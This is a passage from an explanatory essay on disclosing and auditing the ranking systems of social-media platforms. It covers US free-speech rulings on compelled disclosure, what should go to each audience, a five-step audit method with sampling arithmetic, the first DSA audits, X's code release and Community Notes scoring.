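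Under that distinction, a platform seeking the strongest protection would have to argue that its ranking expresses its own judgement. Some companies would then find it hard to keep telling users that the feed only shows them what they want.

The Texas law also required platforms to publish information about how they use ranking algorithms. The Fifth Circuit upheld that requirement under the lenient test in 2022. The Supreme Court did not review the requirement, but it vacated the whole judgment, so the question remained unsettled.

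X won a clearer victory in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024). California had required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional, because it made companies take positions on contested subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce it.

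Keeping disclosures confidential does not remove the problem. In NetChoice v. Bonta, decided a few weeks before the X ruling, the same court blocked a California requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny even though companies would have given their reports to the state, not the public. In September 2025, however, it largely refused to block another California law, which limits personalised feeds for minors. It reasoned that whether a feed's algorithm is expressive depends on facts about that algorithm.

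None of these rulings decided whether a state may require a platform to publish its weights, but they suggest that a law is safer if it requires numbers. A survey's weight of 4 is a fact about a product, whereas an explanation of why a finished video is valuable to viewers is an opinion. Requiring a platform to explain how its ranking treats extremism would resemble the law that California had to abandon. Loi and colleagues' demand that platforms justify their goals would therefore be harder to impose in the United States than a requirement to publish a table of weights. The constitutional objection applies only to compelled disclosure, so it gives companies no reason to avoid publishing voluntarily.

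### What users can take in

A platform can also hide information by releasing it among too much other material. Coleman suggested that people could give X's source code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. The code was 370,523 lines long by Bax's count. Without the prompts or the production model, even a reader who understood all of it would have to guess at some of the answers.

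In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) studied what six large platforms show people in their mobile apps about recommendations, advertisements and moderation. They collected 210 cues, meaning labels, explanations and controls. Only 9% of the cues about recommendations appeared beside the content, compared with 36% of those about advertisements. Of the recommendation cues, 7% led to a history, log or archive that a user could check, and 2% offered a way to contest a decision. Across all three subjects, 86% of the cues that let people take an action gave no information about its effect.

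Guo and Wei did not measure what users understood, so their figures can't show how much detail people can absorb. The figures do show that the platforms have hardly tried the simplest improvements. Users typically needed two steps to reach a cue in a menu and four to reach one in the settings, and most people will not take four steps to learn why they are seeing a video. The invented service could put one sentence behind a single tap: "We expect you to watch most of this and to find it worth your time." It could also state, beside "Not interested", how long the choice lasts and whether it affects one creator or a whole subject.

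### Delay, ranges and supervised inspection

A company that can't safely publish an item today may be able to publish it later. AI Futures concedes that platforms must be free to act quickly in an emergency, such as when a ranking change accidentally promotes a conspiracy theory. The service can therefore halve the scores of videos about a dangerous challenge immediately and publish the log entry two weeks later. Delay also suits old spam rules and failed tests, but it works poorly for weights because engineers adjust them often. With a six-month delay, readers in December would be studying June's weights.

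Publishing a range can protect a limit while still informing readers. If the service states that its limit on repeated shares is between 20 and 100 an hour, a cautious spammer has to stop at 20 instead of 50. A range for a weight has to be narrow enough to answer readers' main question. In the first example, video B overtakes video A when the survey's weight passes 0.75, so a range of 0.8 to 1.2 would show which video ranks higher, but a range of 0.5 to 1 would not.

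Supervised inspection is for items that should not leave the company. Outsiders examine the code, model or data in a controlled environment and take away only their results. Tech Policy Press argued in 2022 that good audits could provide most of the benefits of open code and data without making either public, though it knew of no completed audit of a recommender at the time. The public would have to trust the auditor, so publication is better for anything that is safe to publish.

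### Who should get each item

The table assigns the parts of the invented service's record to five audiences. It lists vetted researchers separately from auditors because researchers need to publish their findings, while auditors can work under a duty of confidentiality.

| Item | Public | Users | Vetted researchers | Auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label definitions | Full | One sentence beside the video | Full | Full, with logging code | Full |
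| Formula, weights and adjustments | Full | Main reasons in plain words | Full | Full, with code | Full |
| Reward function, discount factor and episode | Full | Goal in one sentence | Full | Full, with code | Full |
| Learned value model | Loss weights, exchange rates, surrogate's errors | — | Supervised queries | Frozen copy | Frozen copy |
| Release metrics and rule | Full | — | Full | Full | Full |
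| Results for released changes | Full, with revenue as a range | — | Full | Full | Full |
| Results for rejected changes | After six months | — | On request | Full | Full |
| Change log | Full; emergency changes after two weeks | Notice of major changes | Full | Full, at once | Full, at once |
| Spam rules and their prompts | Purpose, exemptions and ranges | Own tagged posts, with an appeal | Supervised inspection | Full | Full |
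| Prompts that judge quality | Full | Criteria in plain words | Full | Full | Full |
| Training data | Totals with noise | Own data | Supervised, without names | Supervised | Supervised |

The weights can be public without every user having to read them. The public column is for journalists, creators, rival companies and anyone else who is curious, while the users' column lists what the service shows people without being asked. In the United States, a legislature might not be able to require every disclosure in the table, but the company could still adopt it as its own policy.

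The service should also publish a list of what it withholds, because readers can't question an omission they don't know about. Each entry should state what is withheld and why, who has inspected it, and when the decision will be reviewed. The entry for the limit on repeated shares could read: "The limit is between 20 and 100 an hour. We withhold the exact number to stop spammers from staying just below it. Our auditor inspected it on 1 December 2026, and we will review this decision in June 2027."

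## Check that the disclosure is true

According to the invented service's list of withheld items, an auditor inspected the limit on repeated shares. The value of that inspection depends on what the auditor examined. An auditor who read only the company's document would know that it gives the limit as 50, but would have to examine the software to find out whether it uses that number. The same is true of every label, weight and reward in the record.

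A thorough audit takes five steps, and each can catch errors that the earlier ones would miss.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the record to what is running | Settings and software on servers the auditor picks | The record gives the survey a weight of 4, but some servers use 1 |
| 2. Replay logged requests | Logs of candidates, predictions, scores and final order; saved models | The recomputed score or order differs from the log |
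| 3. Rebuild training labels | Supervised access to raw viewing events and survey answers | The published rule gives "not a finish", but the training data has "finish" |
| 4. Change one input | A frozen copy of the whole ranking system | The score stays still when it should move, or moves when it should not |
| 5. Compare with feeds collected outside | Volunteers and test accounts, plus the logs of their requests | A volunteer's screen shows a video that is missing from the logged ranking |

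### Match the record to what is running

The auditor first lists every ranking system the service runs, then compares the record with the settings on the servers. Reading the source code is not enough. Every weight in Twitter's 2023 code had a default of 0, so an auditor who read only the code would have concluded that no behaviour affected the ranking.

The auditor can quickly check a model of several gigabytes against the saved copy by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the string. The auditor should choose which servers to check and when, because the company could otherwise prepare one server to pass the check.

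Large services rarely run only one version of their ranking system. The invented service runs test versions for some viewers, a version it froze on 1 December for a holdout group, and the main version for everyone else. If the record describes only the main version, the auditor will find mismatches that have innocent explanations and may overlook one that doesn't. The record should list every version in use and the share of viewers who get it.

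### Replay real requests

For the second step, the auditor writes a small program from the published formula, without using the company's code, and runs it on logged predictions. Since 30 November the formula has been

score = P(finish) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × P(says "worth my time")

Suppose the log lists predictions of 0.50, 0.012 and 0.60 for a video. The video's score should be 0.50 + 0.12 + 2.40 = 3.02. If the log shows 1.22 instead, the survey term added only 0.60, so the system still used the old weight of 1 for this request.

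If the auditor can see the predictions and scores, they could work out the weights without being told them. Three videos whose predictions are different enough give three equations for the three unknown weights.

A matching score confirms the formula but not the predictions that went into it. The auditor therefore also runs the saved model on the logged information about the viewer and the video, and checks that it produces the same predictions. The auditor then applies the later adjustments in their published order and compares the result with what the service sent to the viewer's phone. Small differences are normal because processors round numbers differently, so the auditor should set a tolerance, such as 0.0001, before starting. If the service randomises some recommendations, it has to log the random numbers too.

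### How many replays are enough

If a fraction p of all requests would fail the replay, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 requests, the auditor finds the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994

If the auditor finds no mismatches, the true mismatch rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% or more would have given the auditor less than a 5% chance of finding none. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the sample size.

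| Random replays without a mismatch | Upper limit on the mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One mismatch in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The auditor should still find out what caused it, because a rounding error and a secret boost count the same in this calculation.

Even with a limit of 1%, an audit can miss a boost that affects few requests. Suppose an engineer has secretly boosted one creator, whose videos are candidates in 1 request out of 10,000. A random sample of 300 requests has only a 3% chance of including one of these. If the auditor instead samples only requests in which that creator's videos were candidates, the boost will show up every time. A Slashdot commenter suspected that X gives Elon Musk's posts an extra boost, so an audit of X should include a sample of requests that involve his posts.

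The sample also has to be large enough for each part of the service. If the service runs six ranking systems and the auditor divides 300 replays equally among them, finding no mismatches only rules out mismatch rates above 5.8% for each system.

None of this covers requests missing from the log. To check for gaps, the auditor can make 60 requests from test accounts and look for them in the log. If all 60 are there, the auditor can conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of requests are missing, provided the company could not recognise the accounts.

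### Rebuild the labels

A replay can't reveal wrong labels, because a model trained on them will still reproduce its predictions exactly. In the third step, the auditor therefore draws a random sample of raw viewing events, applies the published label rule and compares the results with the training data. The invented service counts a video as finished once someone has watched 80% of it or three minutes, in one sitting and not counting repeat viewing.

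| Raw event | Published rule | Training data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute video, played for 3 minutes 10 seconds | Finish | Finish | — |
| 20-second clip, first half played twice | Not a finish | Finish | The software counts replays |
| 40-minute video, played for 2 minutes in the morning and 2 in the evening | Not a finish | Finish | The software adds sittings together |

Training can go wrong even when every label is right. The service keeps only one in ten negative examples and is supposed to count each of them ten times. Suppose a software update removed that weighting. If viewers started 100 videos and finished 44, the model would learn from 44 positives and about 6 negatives. Its average P(finish) would be close to 0.89 instead of 0.44, although every label and every replay would pass. The auditor can catch this by comparing predictions with outcomes. If viewers finish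 only about half of the videos that the model gives a 90% chance, something went wrong in training.

When a language model wrote the labels, the auditor can rerun the recorded model version and prompt on the fixed set of videos that people have judged.

### Change one input at a time

In the fourth step, the auditor uses the frozen copy. Raising P(says "worth my time") for one video from 0.50 to 0.60 should raise its score by 0.40, and adding a request to share the video should reduce the sharing term to zero. If the value model is learned, the auditor uses the paired-item tests and sampled exchange rates instead of this arithmetic.

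The auditor should also change factors that the record leaves out. The invented service's record doesn't list buying advertisements as a way for creators to rank higher. If changing a creator's advertising budget changes a video's score, the record is incomplete.

The same method can test the non-profiling feed that Article 38 of the DSA requires. The auditor swaps the histories of two viewers with very different histories and requests the feed again with everything else unchanged. The order should stay the same. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors in the first DSA audits could confirm that such an option existed, but not whether it eliminated profiling or merely used less personal data. The swap would show which was true for every pair of viewers tested.

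### Compare with feeds collected outside

In the first four steps, the auditor mostly examines material that the company supplies. A company could give auditors logs that differ from what it showed users. In the last step, volunteers record their feeds with a browser extension, and the auditor compares the recordings with the log entries for the same requests. The videos and their order should match, apart from small differences caused by a feed refreshing while somebody is scrolling.

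Researchers have already used test accounts to expose one false disclosure. In a study recounted by Solarova and colleagues, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor would not have found this error by reading TikTok's description of the feature.

### What auditors have done under Article 37

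Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking claims other than historical financial accounts. Its methods include re-performance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure, so replaying requests would fit the standard.

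The table summarises how auditors tested the duties in Article 27 and the related right to a feed without profiling. It draws on Solarova and colleagues, Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), and BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

| Service and year of report | What the auditor described |
|---|---|
| YouTube, 2024 | Compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options |
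| Facebook and Instagram, 2024 | Checked that users could find and change their options |
| TikTok, 2024 | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommenders |
| Pinterest, 2024 | Read code and model documentation to see what opting out of profiling changed |
| Snapchat, 2024 | Checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of systems under its own policies |
| X, 2024 | Planned detailed tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |
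| X, 2025 | Questioned X and inspected its terms, public documentation and interface |

None of these descriptions mentions checking a training label or the value of a weight. Chapman asked whether the first auditors had considered input data, predictions, scores or weights, and found little discussion of platform data in their reports. The public versions omit confidential material, so auditors may have done more than readers can see.

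BDO's audit of X covers August 2024 to June 2025 and gives a "Positive" conclusion on all three parts of Article 27. To check that X had met its duty to give reasons for the relative importance of the main parameters, BDO questioned X and confirmed that the public documentation contained reasons. The published report is partly redacted, but the visible text describes no test of whether those reasons were true, and the procedure it does describe would not have detected a false explanation.

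KPMG's audit of TikTok looks worse but is more informative. KPMG could not confirm that users' choices had changed their recommendations throughout the year, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made". A complete change log with saved versions would have supplied much of that evidence. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive conclusions for claims with little published support. Since platforms choose and pay their auditors, this pattern gives auditors a reason not to report what they could not test.

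Readers can learn very little about ranking from the overall audit opinions. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Compact (2026), drawing on a review by KPMG, reports that 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the second round, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. X's overall opinion was negative because BDO could not judge ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating. These included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, so BDO gave no opinion on the part of the law under which the Commission was examining X's recommender. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) counts four cases in which auditors withheld an opinion on systemic risk because of an investigation.

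Auditors also tolerate some error. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for several of the duties EY audited at Google, a control had to work for at least 95% of the audit period, with an error rate of no more than 5%. If an auditor applied this to ranking weights, a service could run undisclosed weights for 18 days a year and stay within that threshold, which is long enough to cover the end of an election campaign. EY could still object to a smaller error that it considered serious. The report also lists Article 27.1, on disclosing the main parameters, among ten provisions on which EY had made recommendations for at least one Google service.

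An option can also pass a technical test and still be hard to use. In March 2026, the Brussels-based digital rights organisation EDRi complained that YouTube makes its non-profiled feed "counter-intuitive and difficult to access" (EDRi, 2026). EY's 2024 before-and-after comparison does not address that complaint, because it showed only what the options did once somebody had changed them.

### X's promise of outside confirmation

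When Musk promised on 15 July 2026 to publish X's code, he also said X would invite third parties to examine the running system and confirm that it used that code (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). To keep this promise, X would have to let reviewers do at least the first step of the audit on its servers.

X's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch that the August release let people run the ranker and the scoring code themselves. Researchers can therefore test how the code responds to inputs they make up, but this does not show that X's servers run the same code. A commenter on Slashdot expected most of the published code to be genuine but doubted that it would include the "levers" that staff can pull on the live system. It is sensible to check for these, because staff can change a weight, a switch or a list of exempt accounts without changing the code.

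SpaceXAI invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Tang warns that releasing only the running model's learned weights could lead to fraud and "would not even pin which system was released". People outside the company could not tell whether the weights they downloaded were the ones in use.

Tang proposes three remedies for AI models in general:

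- The company publishes a hash for every version it puts into use.
- It runs tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed record of the software it ran.
- It deposits an identical copy with a third party, who releases it later so that people can check the earlier records.

Until that release, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model.

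These remedies could work for a feed, with some effort. X could attach a hash to every feed it sends, and volunteers could check the hashes they receive against the published list. But X could attach the right hash to a feed produced by different software, so reviewers would still need the signed records or access to the servers. A ranker that retrains continuously would also need a new hash after every update.

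As of early December, no outside reviewer appears to have published the confirmation that Musk promised. Tang's post describes help with the release but does not mention an inspection of X's servers. Readers can follow X's later changes to the code, but they still have to trust that each published version is the one X uses.

### Community Notes can be recomputed

X already runs one scoring system whose results outsiders can check. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software treats these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. X's documentation, as it stood in 2025, gives this main formula for the rating that contributor u will give note n:

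predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general baseline, and iᵤ is higher for contributors who rate generously. The terms fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the contributor and the note, which the software infers from the ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after the formula accounts for viewpoint. In the main model, X shows a note as helpful if it has at least five ratings and its iₙ is 0.40 or more.

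The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the i terms as on the f terms, so the fit attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high iₙ only if its support comes from more than one side.

To illustrate the effect, suppose that contributors on one side have fᵤ = 1, those on the other have fᵤ = −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.20 for everyone. This example leaves out the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

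| | Note J | Note K |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the first side | 0.70 (50 people) | 1.00 (90 people) |
| Average rating from the second side | 0.70 (50 people) | 0.10 (10 people) |
| Average of all ratings | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| fₙ | 0 | 0.45 |
| iₙ | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Shown as helpful? | Yes | No |

Note K has the higher average because most of its raters come from the side that likes it. The model attributes much of that support to viewpoint, so K misses the threshold.

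X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, with IDs in place of contributors' names. An outsider can download both, run the program and compare the results with the notes that X displays. They need to run the full program because X uses several versions of the model and additional rules that can change a note's status. If the results differ and the timing of the data is not the reason, X should explain the difference.

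Outsiders still have to trust that the ratings file is complete and that the raters are real people. Contributors can help check that the file is complete. Anyone who has written a note can use it to find their own code number in the data, then see whether the file includes the ratings they gave.

X could not open its main feed in the same way without publishing what people read. A note has one status for everyone, based on ratings that contributors give for this purpose, but a feed depends on each person's private history. CSMaP described Twitter's system as "effectively different for everyone". Replacing names with code numbers in the published histories would not protect people, because a detailed record of what somebody read and liked can identify them.

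A platform could instead let each person check their own feed. The invented service could give viewers a file with the three predictions it used to rank each video it showed them. Viewers could then calculate the scores using the published weights and check whether they matched the order of the videos. This would reveal a false weight, but not whether the predictions were accurate.

### What outside audits can recover about weights

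Without those predictions, outsiders can learn much less about weights. One method is to create test accounts and have software operate them as ordinary users would. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulated users for DSA audits because they can show how a system behaves rather than how its documents describe it. The method suits questions about results, such as whether a 15-year-old's account starts to receive videos about extreme dieting.

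Such a test measures how an account's behaviour changes its recommendations, not the weights in the scoring formula. Suppose one group of test accounts likes ten gardening videos and another comments on ten. Afterwards, the first group gets 4 extra gardening videos per 100, and the second gets 12. This doesn't show that the formula gives a comment three times the weight of a like, because the accounts' behaviour is an input to the models, whereas a weight applies to what the models predict people will do next. The models may treat a comment as stronger evidence of interest in gardening even if the formula has no term for comments.

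Test accounts also need a comparison group. Two identical accounts may get different feeds by chance, so researchers have to run several of each kind and measure the normal variation. Solarova and colleagues warn that even session length or an account's settings can change the conclusions.

Donated data come from people with real histories, as in the Milli audit, but they don't include the model's predictions. In the first example from the invented service, an outsider who sees video A above video B can conclude that the survey's weight is below 0.75 only if they have guessed the predictions correctly. If the service's model gave B a 0.50 chance of a "yes" in the survey instead of 0.70, A would stay on top up to a weight of 1.5, so a modest error in one guess would double the limit. Collecting more feeds would reduce random errors, but not an error shared by all the guesses.

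Outsiders are better placed to disprove specific claims. If a platform says it ranks posts strictly from newest to oldest, a single feed with an older post above a newer one disproves it. Volunteers who record their feeds every day can also spot sudden changes. If thousands of feeds shift on a day when the company logged no change, the cause could be a news event, a retrained model or an undisclosed weight. An auditor with access to the servers could then replay requests from the day before and the day after to find the cause.
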